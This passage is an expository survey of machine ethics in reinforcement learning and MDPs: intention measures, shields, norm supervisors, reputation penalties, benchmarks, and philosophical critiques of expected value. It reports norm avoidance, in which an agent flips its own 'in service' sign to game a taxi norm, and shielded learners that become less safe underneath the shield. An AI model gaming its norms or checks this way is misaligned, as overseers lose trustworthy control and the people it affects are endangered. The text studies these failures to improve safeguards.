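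A model checker finds the highest and lowest probabilities of the event under any policy, $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$, and its probability under the machine's own policy, $P_\pi$. The scope of agency is the machine's power over the event, and the intention quotient is the position of its policy within that range:

$$\sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

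A quotient of 1 means that no policy would have made the event more likely, and a quotient of 0 means that none would have made it less likely. For a sequence of states, the method averages the scope and takes a weighted average of the quotient, with more weight on states where the scope is larger. In their tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5, and then count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

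Their example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view and the road is slippery. The MDP has about 120,000 states, and the car can brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. To keep the comparison realistic, the researchers exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

In the states leading up to the collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so there was too little evidence for a verdict. The method then generates similar scenarios that also end in a collision. It varies how slippery the road is and where, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there. It adds five scenarios at a time until the averages allow a verdict:

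| Scenarios, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 scenarios, the method produces evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also compared this car with two others in the same scene. The original car had a quotient of 0.86 in this comparison. The second car had 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which is evidence against intention. The third had 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive.

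The extra scenarios help to tell cars apart, but they also change what the verdict measures. The original collision is only one of the 21 scenarios behind it, and on the real road even the best policy could have done little to prevent that collision. The verdict is therefore mostly about how the car behaves when it has more control, which is closer to evidence of a driver's habits than to evidence about one crash. The model is also crude. Even on the most lenient reading of its formula, it counts any pedestrian within 5 metres of the car in both directions as hit.

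### A high score without a purpose

The intention quotient measures how well a policy brings about an event, not why the machine follows the policy. Hal's policy of taking the insulin at once has a quotient of 1 for his own survival. It also has a quotient of 1 for Carla's death, because no policy in the model is more likely to kill her. In the original case, only the small scope of 0.25 prevents the conclusion that he meant to kill her.

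If the theft instead gives Carla a 0.55 chance of dying, while Hal's own risk stays at 0.25, stealing still leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting throughout (0.80 against 0.84). Hal will therefore still steal if he only wants to minimise deaths. But the scope for Carla's death is now 0.55, which the method counts as evidence that he intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test still classes her death as a side effect, because he would steal even if her fate were settled. The quotient can't distinguish intended deaths from side effects, since a murderer and a desperate man may follow the same policy. Similarly, a car designed only to arrive quickly could get a high intention score for hitting pedestrians if it never slowed down for them.

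Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because an MDP doesn't show what the agent believed. If Hal wrongly believed that Carla had a spare supply, his policy would look the same. A later thesis that develops the method, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), adds that a random agent might behave like an intentional one by chance. For example, a machine that picked one of Hal's three policies at random would have a one in three chance of a perfect score for killing Carla.

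The method also needs an accurate model of the surroundings and a way to translate a machine such as a neural network into a policy for that model. If the investigators can also obtain the machine's reward function, they can check whether it rewards the harm. A reward for hitting pedestrians would be much stronger evidence of a purpose than a quotient of 0.84, although it might be better evidence of the designer's purpose than of the car's.

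## Agents that learn their policies

Many machines learn their policies through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards, rather than following policies that someone wrote or calculated. A learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or rewards in advance, but most of the exact results in the earlier sections depend on knowing them.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards what just happened:

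$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a learner in Hal's position starts with every estimate at 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. If both people die in its first theft, its estimate for stealing falls to −2. If Hal survives its first wait, its estimate for waiting stays at 0. The learner now prefers waiting, although the true values are −5 for stealing and −8 for waiting. It will discover the mistake only after Hal has died several more times.

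In a simulator, those deaths harm nobody. In the real world, twenty trial thefts from twenty neighbours would kill five of them on average.

Exact probabilities also become estimates. A model checker calculates Carla's risk from the theft as 0.25, but an estimate from 100 observed thefts will usually fall between 0.17 and 0.33. Even if a learned policy does no harm in 2,400 test runs, its true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 800. Proofs about rewards become less useful too. Ethical embedding guarantees that the best policy is ethical, but a learner may never find it.

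### What designers usually change

The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* searched seven databases for work published before January 4, 2024, and narrowed 605 results to 62 papers. Its tables list 22 papers that put ethics into the reward function, 8 that change the policy and 3 that change the value function. By type of learning, 14 use ordinary reinforcement learning, 13 use several objectives, and 7 use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers a reward from demonstrations. Only 3 use constrained or safe reinforcement learning, the type most concerned with harm during training.

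The review also sorts papers by ethical theory, with 12 under deontology, 11 under consequentialism, 4 under virtue ethics and 13 under the values of human experts. These counts are weak evidence of what researchers believe, because most papers didn't state their ethical assumptions and the reviewers generally classed a paper as consequentialist if it didn't explicitly encode rules or norms.

The testing was poor because research teams rarely used the same test problems and usually compared their agent with one that had no ethics, which is easy to beat. One of the few shared problems was a "vegan" version of the game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat the ghosts.

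### Shields

A shield is a program that stands between the learner and its environment and blocks forbidden actions. It needs a formal rule and enough knowledge of the environment to predict which actions would break that rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built one for agents that knew the transition probabilities but not the rewards. Their shield blocks any action that would violate the PCTL formula in the agent's obligation.

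They tested it on 24 randomly generated grids of 12 by 12 squares. Each grid had 10 coins worth 5 points each, 10 pits that deducted 10 points and ended the run, and a goal worth 10 points. The agent was obliged to never enter a square with a coin, with probability above 0.75, which conflicted directly with the reward. It started with arbitrary guesses about the rewards and corrected them as it explored.

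With the shield on, the agent never took an action that violated its obligation. But Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report that, for certain starting guesses about the rewards, the agent's policy became less and less safe when it learned only from its estimated rewards. Without the shield, that policy would have met the obligation with a probability below 0.2 on average. The shield prevented the violations, so nothing in the training discouraged the agent from attempting them.

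They also trained agents under the shield with their alternating gradient method, which raises the policy's own probability of meeting the obligation whenever it is too low. They suggest that designers could then remove the shield to save computing power. This is a little optimistic, because the average probability rose towards 0.75 but levelled off below it.

The simplest solution is to leave the shield on. Singh and colleagues object that the safety then lies in the shield and not in the agent. This hardly matters to a bystander as long as the shield works, but it matters a great deal if the shield's model of the world is wrong or if someone copies the learned policy into another machine without the shield.

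### Supervisors that reason about norms

A normative supervisor signals to the learner when the learner has broken a rule, so that the learner can take this into account. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes such a design by Neufeld and co-authors. At each step, the supervisor receives labels that describe the current state, such as "left the shop with an unpaid item". It applies rules for interpreting these labels, such as that leaving with an unpaid item counts as stealing, and then checks the result against a list of obligations and prohibitions.

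The agent learns two estimates for each action, its expected reward and its expected number of violations. It chooses the action with the fewest expected violations and uses expected reward only to break ties. If the only norm is a ban on theft, a learner in Hal's position will therefore wait throughout. Learned estimates are rarely exactly equal, however, so the designer has to set thresholds for what counts as a difference. Alcaraz calls the choice of thresholds arbitrary and adds that the design can handle conflicting norms only in limited ways.

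Alcaraz's own system treats the learner as Pinocchio, who chases rewards, and the supervisor as Jiminy Cricket, who advises him. It is a pipeline from norms to a trained agent:

1. The user obtains a list of norms by some existing method. An algorithm then searches records of behaviour for the exceptions to each norm and represents them as a graph of arguments that attack one another.
2. After each action, a component called the judge collects the arguments of several stakeholders about each norm. It returns −1 if the agent has violated a norm that still applies, and 0 otherwise.
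3. The agent learns from these verdicts together with the reward for its task.

One example norm is that a vehicle must not stop on the road. A taxi company argues for an exception for taxis. This argument attacks the norm, and if nothing attacks the argument, the norm doesn't apply and the judge returns 0. If there is a parking space nearby, the police have an argument against the exception. The norm then applies, and the judge returns −1 for a taxi that stops on the road. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can determine which one prevails.

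The judge considers only the state that the agent has reached, so the stakeholders don't need to argue about probabilities. If an action leads to a violation one time in ten, the agent gradually learns that the action's expected number of violations is 0.1. This is a sensible way to combine logic with chance. But the agent learns what a norm forbids by violating it, so training should take place in a simulator.

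The system is also vulnerable to what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as other agents game their rewards. For example, the exception that lets taxis stop on the road applies only to taxis in service. An agent that controls its own "in service" sign can switch it on whenever it stops, and the judge will find no violation. Alcaraz doubts that drafting the norms more carefully would prevent this, since programmers have often overlooked conceptual flaws.

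The system has another weakness because a human operator can switch a norm on or off. This control helps when the stakeholders' arguments don't fit the situation, but an attacker who gained access could also use it. Alcaraz suggests a separate set of sensitive norms that nobody can override.

### Reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with norms learned from data. The written rules cover safety and law, and the system enforces them by replacing any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The learned norms describe how people usually behave, and the agent can break them but is penalized for it.

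The cost depends on the agent's reputation, $w$, a number from 0 to 1. Let $\delta_t$ measure how well the action chosen at time $t$ complies with whichever set of norms it violates more, with 1 for full compliance. The reputation then changes as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\big(w_t + \alpha(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\ \delta_t\big).$$

A violation lowers the agent's reputation immediately, and compliance restores it, slowly at first and then faster. A larger $\alpha$ speeds up this recovery. The system multiplies positive rewards by $w$ and negative ones by $2 - w$, so an agent with a reputation of 0 receives no positive rewards and double penalties.

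When the agent chooses a forbidden action, this method replaces the action and, unlike a plain shield, also lowers the agent's reputation. This gives the agent a reason to stop choosing it. The method might therefore avoid the problem that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found, but Varys and colleagues didn't test a trained agent with the rules switched off.

They illustrate the effect of $\alpha$ with a grid in which the goal is worth 100, other steps cost 1, and a social norm forbids walking on the lawn. The table gives the total discounted reward for three routes:

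| $\alpha$ | Steps to recover from 0 | Worst offender | Lesser offender | Keeps off the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

Nearly all the reward comes at the goal, so the agent can walk on the lawn without much loss if its reputation recovers before the agent arrives. The agent prefers the lawful route only when recovery takes at least nine steps. A designer therefore has to adjust $\alpha$ to the length of the task, much as a fixed penalty has to be matched to what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

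The agent also loses little by committing further violations once its reputation is at 0. If recovery takes 45 steps, one serious violation keeps its reputation below 1 for about 45 steps, while ten in a row keep it there for about 54.

Varys and colleagues then trained a simulated car to cross a junction where another vehicle had priority. The written rules covered speed, safety and priority, and a neural network learned the normal range of speeds from simulated human drivers. These drivers took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. A car with only the written rules took about 150, because it accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting. A car with only the learned norms took about 160. It accelerated like a human but drove through the junction without stopping, which could have endangered other vehicles.

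With both sets of norms and $\alpha = 0.1$, the car took 225 steps on average, and its driving did not differ significantly from the simulated humans' ($p = 0.42$). With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 10, it took about 200 steps, which was too fast. The comparison is good evidence for using both kinds of norm. The close match to human driving is less impressive, because Varys and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ until one produced it. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish sociable driving from antisocial driving that is legal and appears in the data.

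### Correcting a robot in operation

A designer can also leave the learned policy unchanged and correct the machine's behaviour while it runs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* does this with SLEEC rules. The enforcement software reads conditions from the robot's sensors, finds the rules that apply, and sends the robot tasks that override its current plans. The robot can make those plans by any method, including learning.

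The researchers wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet, and revised them after interviewing four experts. They then tested the software on 750 random combinations of conditions. It selected the obligation the rules required in every case, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but this should rarely matter because published sets of SLEEC rules are small.

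These tests checked the software against the rules, and one of the rules is worrying. If a patient isn't exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The exceptions are:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

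Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. A patient who injures their back while completing every repetition will therefore be shown the next exercise. The researchers chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they say the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems. The 750 tests couldn't have revealed the problem with this order, because the expected answers came from the same reading of the rules. A scenario test of the kind Dennis and Fisher recommend, with an injured patient and an obvious right answer, would have revealed it.

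The paper lists three ways enforcement can fail: there are no rules, the rules are incomplete, or the robot doesn't carry out its obligations. The prototype on a real humanoid robot failed in a small way of the last kind, because it didn't yet support time limits such as the minute's rest. Enforcement also starts only once a triggering condition is true, so, like the ethical governors described earlier, it may come too late to prevent a situation in which every option is bad.

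### Dilemmas with ranked norms

The benchmark *MoralityGym* is the kind of shared test that the systematic review found to be missing. It contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In each, a robot has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals or other robots. The robot can move, wait, pull levers and push bystanders.

A norm in this benchmark has four parts: a name for some pattern of behaviour, a function that measures how far a policy shows that pattern, a priority, and a statement of whether the norm requires or forbids it. A "morality chain" is a list of norms in order of priority. The lowest norm has weight 1, and the weight of each higher norm is

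$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j + 1\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of norms and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should matter. Setting $\beta = 0.01$ gives the weights of 200 and 1 in the trolley example described earlier. With four norms, the highest weight is over two million.

The reward for the robot's task takes no account of other people. The robot loses 1 point per step, gains 100 at the goal and loses 100 if it is hurt. A separate moral cost records violations of the chain. The researchers compared five agents:

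- One acted at random.
- One learned from the task reward alone, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.
- One used PPO with the moral cost subtracted from the reward.
- Two tried to keep the moral cost below a limit, one with an adjustable penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) and the other with constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

The table shows their moral scores in four cases, and the best possible score is 1. PushOrSwitch is the trolley example, in which the robot can do nothing, divert the trolley or push a bystander.

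| Problem and top priority | Random | Task reward only | Cost subtracted | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushOrSwitch, avoid direct personal harm | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 |
| PushOrSwitch, minimise harm to humans | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.946 | 0.037 | 0.873 |
| PushOrSwitch with self-sacrifice, avoid direct personal harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 |
| Switch7, a problem with several levers, minimise harm to humans | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 |

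The benchmark's main table has 14 such cases, and the agent with the cost subtracted scored highest in all of them. The agent trained on the task reward alone did worse than random in 12, and PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random in 13, although it was designed to respect a limit. The random agent scored 0.955 in the third case, so a high score can mean very little without a baseline for comparison.

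The success of subtracting the cost is less surprising than it looks, because the cost and the final score use the same norms and weights, so the agent was trained on nearly the same measure used to evaluate it. The limits may also work poorly in dilemmas. If every option has some moral cost, a strict limit is impossible to meet and a loose one may permit the wrong choice.

The moral cost also counts an event such as pushing someone only the first time it happens in a game. Once the robot has pushed one person, pushing a second adds nothing under that norm, although any extra deaths still count under the norm about total harm. The final score is an average over test games, 100 by default, so an agent that pushes someone in one game in 1,000 will probably get full marks on the norm against pushing.

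### Ethical on average, or in every run

Singh and colleagues designed their study of the survival game Craftax around this weakness of averages. Let $G$ be the totals for one run and $u(G)$ their worth. A designer can apply $u$ to the average run, which gives $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$, or apply it to each run and average the results, which gives $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. Suppose that more than one death is unacceptable in the insulin case. Taking the insulin at once leads to 0.5 deaths on average, which is acceptable if $u$ is applied to the average run. But one run in ten ends with two deaths, and applying $u$ to each run penalizes those runs.

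Singh and colleagues trained agents in 183 runs of a billion steps each. They used four methods: penalties, some of which ended the game after a violation; a range of fixed weights; a self-adjusting penalty; and the reward described earlier, which is based on the worth of a whole game. For the final tests, they let every game continue after a violation and counted each killing. The game itself records only the first killing of each type of creature, so using its records would have made the worst agents look much better.

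The four methods were indistinguishable by average score and average violations. The unrestricted agent scored 37.1 on average, and every method scored about 31 or 32 when it reduced killings almost to zero. Singh and colleagues had expected this because both averages are weighted sums of the occupancy measures used in the linear program for constraints. The advantage of a method that judges whole games therefore has to appear in how the violations are spread across games, not in either average.

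The agent with a fixed weight broke the limit of one killing per game far more often than the agent rewarded for the value of the whole game, although their average scores were similar. It killed three or more animals in 1.7% of games, while the other agent never did. An agent can therefore look ethical on average and still behave badly in a substantial minority of runs.

The choice of method matters much less if the limit is zero. With an ordinary penalty of 10 points per killing, killings occurred in only about 1% of games, and the score was slightly higher than with the strict version of the new method (31.8 against 30.9). Judging each game separately is mainly useful when the designer tolerates some violations but not many in a single game. In this game, raising the limit from one killing to four lowered the average score by about a point and roughly doubled the average number of killings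 in the worst tenth of games, to 2.10.

Singh and colleagues also trained a neural network to learn the function $u$ from examples they had ranked by a written rule. This worked when the examples included plenty of violations. In a third task, which forbade attacks on distant enemies, no example contained more than one violation. For games with a score of 40, the network rated three violations (−21.9) above one (−26.2). It had learned to rate games without violations above games with one, but the examples gave it no evidence about how to rank games with more.

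A game of Craftax has a clear beginning and end, but a household robot's work may not, so its designer has to decide what counts as one run. If each run ends at midnight, a limit of one violation per run allows 365 violations a year, and a robot that has already committed one today can wait until tomorrow to commit another. The people affected may reasonably want a longer run.

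## Objections to expected value and thresholds as ethics

Most of the methods described so far judge a policy by its expected value, by whether it keeps the probability of some harm below a limit, or by both. These standards suit software well, but many philosophers doubt that either is an adequate account of right and wrong.

### Who bears the risk

Expected value measures how much harm a policy causes on average, but not who faces it. Suppose Hal needs insulin and each of his 25 neighbours has some. He can take all he needs from one neighbour, Carla, which gives her a 0.25 chance of dying, or take a little from all 25, which gives each an independent 0.01 chance. His own risk is the same either way.

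| | Take it all from Carla | Take a little from each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among the neighbours | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest risk to any one neighbour | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Probability that no neighbour dies | 0.75 | 0.78 |

An MDP that counts only deaths rates the two options as equal, although most people would find the second one fairer. The model also leaves out whether anyone agreed to the risk. Carla's death counts as −10 whether Hal broke in or she offered him the insulin knowing the danger. If he steals it and both of them live, the reward is 0, as if he had never endangered her. Carla could reasonably complain that he gambled with her life, even though she survived. Orthodox expected utility theory can't account for this complaint because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it doesn't let the value of an outcome depend on how likely the other outcomes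 were.

A modeller can meet part of the objection by adding to the model. The state can record consent as it does any other fact. Fairness is harder to add. A penalty proportional to the risk Hal imposes doesn't help, because on average it equals a larger penalty for each death. A penalty on the square of each person's risk does favour spreading the risk. If the penalty is 100 times the square, it is 6.25 for taking everything from Carla and 0.25 for taking a little from everyone.

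But a reward applies to one step at a time. If Hal took a little from Carla on 25 separate occasions, with a 0.01 risk each time, the penalties would again add up to about 0.25, although her total risk would be 0.22. The reply therefore works only if the designer protects her by adding a constraint to expected value that limits each person's risk over the whole policy.

The designer still has to decide which distributions of risk are fair. Hansson proposes that a risk to someone is acceptable only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking from which that person benefits. If Hal and Carla are equally likely to run out of insulin, a rule that permits the theft lowers each person's average risk from 0.42 to 0.25, so Carla benefits from the rule even though she loses on this occasion. But if Hal keeps losing his insulin and Carla never loses hers, she gains nothing from the rule.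 A designer can't tell from a model of a single emergency which case applies.

Contractualists, who look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about whether to judge objections to a risk before or after its outcome is known. Suppose delivery robots save everyone in a city of ten million a weekly trip to the shops, but give each person a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident. Most people would accept that risk, since they already take similar ones to save time, and the scheme is acceptable to everyone if judged beforehand. But about ten people will die each year, and judged afterwards, their complaint is much weightier than that of anybody who would have had to walk to the shops. Expected value calculations avoid this dispute by adding up all the small conveniences and comparing the total with ten deaths, but many contractualists reject adding up benefits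 in this way.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a government can reduce air pollution, which adds six months to the average lifespan, or prevent fatal road accidents, which adds three months. A very cautious citizen might prefer preventing accidents, because it removes a small chance of dying young. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a decision-maker should judge the effects on each person by that person's own attitude to risk. Luc Bovens argues that someone who decides for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be. A care robot that maximises the expected length of its user's life treats the user as indifferent to risk without asking.

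### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Suppose a care robot can either save one patient for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people. The expected values are one life and eight lives, so a robot that maximizes expected value takes the chance, and almost certainly lets the patient die without saving anyone else. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough benefit, however improbable, always outweighs a guaranteed one.

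Something similar can happen when a machine weights moral theories by credence. If Hal has a credence of only 0.001 in a theory that gives theft a value of −10,000, that theory lowers the expected value of stealing by 10. This outweighs the 3.4 he gains by the utilitarian measure.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Any cut-off is arbitrary, and its effect depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. With a cut-off of one in a million, a three-in-a-million risk of fire disappears from the calculation if the modeller splits it evenly across five rooms, because each room's risk is below the cut-off. Ignored risks also accumulate. A delivery robot using this cut-off would ignore a one-in-two-million chance of killing someone on each trip, but over two million trips the chance of at least one death is 63%.

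Another remedy is a ceiling on how much good an outcome can contain. Suppose the first thousand lives saved are worth 50 points and each further thousand is worth half as much as the one before, so the total never reaches 100. The robot will now save its patient. But it's hard to see why saving someone should matter less because others are already safe, and the ceiling leads to strange choices when many lives are at stake. Saving 10,000 lives is worth 99.9 points, so the robot would prefer a 50% chance of saving 10,000 people to a 49.5% chance of saving eight billion.

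There is also a serious argument for fanaticism. Suppose a health service can either give an extra year of life to one of a million patients, chosen by lottery, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving every patient a year and a day. Each patient has the same chance of benefiting either way but would gain more from the second option, so each has a reason to prefer it, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

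An opposing argument uses gambles with no upper limit on the number of lives saved. Imagine a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on. The expected value is infinite, so a fanatic prefers the gamble to every one of its possible results. Such an agent will sometimes accept a loss to avoid learning the result. This can't happen in an MDP with finitely many states and a fixed horizon, because a gamble there is never better than its best result.

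Designers can usually avoid this problem by keeping the model small. The worst outcome in Hal's model is two deaths, so a one-in-a-million risk can hardly affect his decision. Leaving out world disasters also ignores small probabilities, but it is reasonable for a care robot. Nobody can tell whether its chance of averting a disaster is one in a billion or one in a hundred billion, and at the second figure the gamble has an expected value of only 0.08 lives. The same omission would be reckless in a system that controls a dam, where rare disasters are the main concern.

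### Prohibitions under risk

An absolute rule against killing innocent people is clear enough when an agent knows what each action will do. When the agent is uncertain, someone has to decide how the rule applies to actions that might kill. Forbidding any chance of a death would forbid driving a friend to the airport and nearly everything a driverless car does. The forbidden-state test of Svegliato and colleagues has this defect, and it lets a car move only because the modeller has set the small probabilities to zero.

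The natural alternative is a threshold, for example a rule against any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. It is hard to say why the figure should be 5% and not 4%. A worse problem is that permitted risks add up. If a machine performs ten independent acts, each with a 1% risk, the chance of at least one death is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096.$$

The threshold permits each act, but together they carry a risk of about 9.6%, nearly twice the limit.

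Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue against thresholds with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The bystander's moral theory permits killing a deliberate murderer but forbids killing someone who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware, and the theory permits shooting when the chance of killing an unaware person is below 5%. The bystander may then shoot either skier considered alone, but may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 7.84%.

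A defender of thresholds could insist on judging each shot separately. The rule would then permit the bystander to kill both skiers with two bullets but forbid killing them with one, because that single shot would carry the full 7.84% risk.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the limit should apply to each potential victim. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of wrongful death, so the number of bullets doesn't matter. This solves the skiers' case, but the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person, as with repeated thefts from Carla. Michael Huemer adds that a limit for each person makes it easier to justify harming crowds. With a limit of 5%, a machine may expose 100 people to a 4.9% risk each, which creates a 99% chance that somebody dies, but it may not expose one person to a 5.1% risk.

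For a machine, a better reply is to apply the limit to the whole policy, as the constraint methods do. A 5% limit then permits five of the 1% acts, with a total risk of 4.9%, and rules out a sixth. This prevents the machine from exceeding the limit by taking one small risk after another. But the machine also turns away a sixth person who needs help and whose case is exactly like the first five.

The designer also has to decide how much activity the limit covers. A robot with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone each day stays under a 5% limit over one year (3.6%) but exceeds it over two (7.0%). Ten robots may each stay under the limit while the fleet as a whole exceeds it. At a large enough scale, somebody's death is nearly certain whatever the robots do, just as any large system of criminal courts will convict some innocent people. A regulator would then have to limit the rate of deaths,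 and choosing an acceptable rate means weighing deaths against benefits, which the prohibition was supposed to avoid.

Some philosophers avoid a threshold by putting a ceiling on the value of benefits and giving violations a penalty larger than that ceiling. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points and killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000, no number of lives saved can justify an action certain to kill an innocent person, but a risk of up to 10% is permissible if enough lives are at stake. Small risks add up smoothly, with no sudden change at 5%. This is probably the best way to fit a prohibition into an MDP, but it has all the drawbacks of a ceiling, and someone has to choose both numbers.

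### Doing the right thing for no moral reason

A machine can behave well even if nothing in its calculation concerns morality. Hal will take the insulin at once whether he cares only about his own survival or counts every death equally. His motive would change his choice if the theft gave Carla a 0.9 chance of dying and left his own risk at 0.25. A selfish Hal would still steal, but an impartial Hal would wait, because stealing would lead to 1.15 expected deaths and waiting to 0.84.

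In August 2026, Knoks and Slavkovik proposed a criterion for when a learning agent's behaviour is moral. Its policy must be morally best, right or fitting, and these words apply only if the model has a separate reward function for morality. They applied the criterion to three systems:

- The Cake or Death problem has such a function, the hidden ethical standard. But the agent asks before acting because asking has the highest expected reward, so it is incidental that its policy is moral.
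- An agent by Noothigattu and colleagues learned from demonstrations not to eat the ghosts in Pac-Man. The reward inferred from the demonstrations mixes success in the game with penalties for eating ghosts, so there is no moral standard by which to judge the agent.
- Later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does better, because it has several moral rewards. But it counts success at the agent's own task as an ethical value that can outrank others, so training may sometimes teach the agent to behave immorally.

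The criterion is useful for catching careless descriptions of agents as "moral", but meeting it does not show that an agent acts for moral reasons. A designer could meet it by moving the penalty for theft into a separate column, without changing what the machine does. Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that moral reasons are of different kinds, such as promises and harms, while a reward is only a number. They favour systems that can explain a verdict by giving the reasons for and against it.

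Dargasz built a system of this kind in 2025 for the delivery robot that has to cross a bridge. The robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from a "moral judge". This could be a person or a group, but in the tests it was a program. If the robot ignores someone in the water, the judge names the neglected duty and the fact that gives rise to it. The robot then adds a rule that if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. It learns in the same way that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push. At each step, the robot does the following:

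1. It lists the morally relevant facts and the duties that follow from them under its rules.
2. It checks whether any action fits all these duties. If none does, the higher-ranked rule prevails. If it hasn't yet learned a ranking, it picks at random.
3. If the remaining duties include a task, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that task takes control. If they only forbid actions, a shield blocks those actions and the robot continues its delivery.
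4. If the judge objects, the robot ranks the neglected rule above the ones it followed.

The judge taught the robot to rank rescuing above not pushing. Dargasz then compared it with a robot trained by ethical embedding, over 1,000 test runs each:

| | Reason-based robot | Reward-based robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone fell into the water | 631 | 874 |
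| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The two duties conflicted in 44 runs and the robot pushed 44 people, so it did what its ranking required. The reward-based robot had learned that there was time to let the person on the bridge move on. It had also learned where the other person would fall in, and it waited there. The reason-based robot made fewer rescues because it often completed its delivery before anyone fell.

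The reward-based robot is clearly better by results alone. Dargasz replies that it had memorised details of one simulation, which would be no use on a real bridge. A judge who doesn't know how long someone can stay afloat may also reasonably put the rescue first. There is some evidence for the point about memorisation. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both robots did badly. The reason-based robot made 99 rescues in 396 cases, and the reward-based robot made 61 in 791. The reason-based robot needed only a new rescue network, whereas the reward-based robot needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining.

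The second point is weaker, because a real rescuer usually has some idea of the odds, and this robot can't use them. Dargasz tested it in a version of the scenario with random outcomes, starting every run in the middle of the dilemma. A collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people in. When that chance rose to 30%, it completed 413 rescues and still pushed 450 people in. The robot's ranking stayed the same because its rules contain facts but no probabilities. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation.

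*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a flawed understanding of ethics, an objection that would apply even to an improved version. If this is right, the robot's rules only record the judge's reasons. That record is still useful, because an inspector can use it to find out why the robot pushed 44 people and change the ranking.

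### Stable character

Virtue ethicists have a different complaint, which is that a good agent needs a reliable character as well as correct decisions. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to learning machines. They argue that fixed rules work badly when situations are ambiguous or keep changing, and that enforcing rules doesn't create lasting habits. A single reward hides trade-offs between values and invites the machine to exploit whatever the reward measures. They define a virtue as a stable tendency of the policy that persists when the incentives, the context or the other agents change. They suggest several ways to develop one:

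- **Social learning.** The machine observes other agents who behave fairly well, such as human demonstrators, and picks up their habits.
- **Several objectives.** Each virtue has its own reward, with minimum levels and limits on harm.
- **A virtuous template.** Training penalises the machine for departing from a model of good behaviour.
- **Wider traditions.** Designers could draw on Confucian ideas about the duties of a role, or on the Daoist preference for minimal intervention, which might mean rewarding actions that are easy to reverse.
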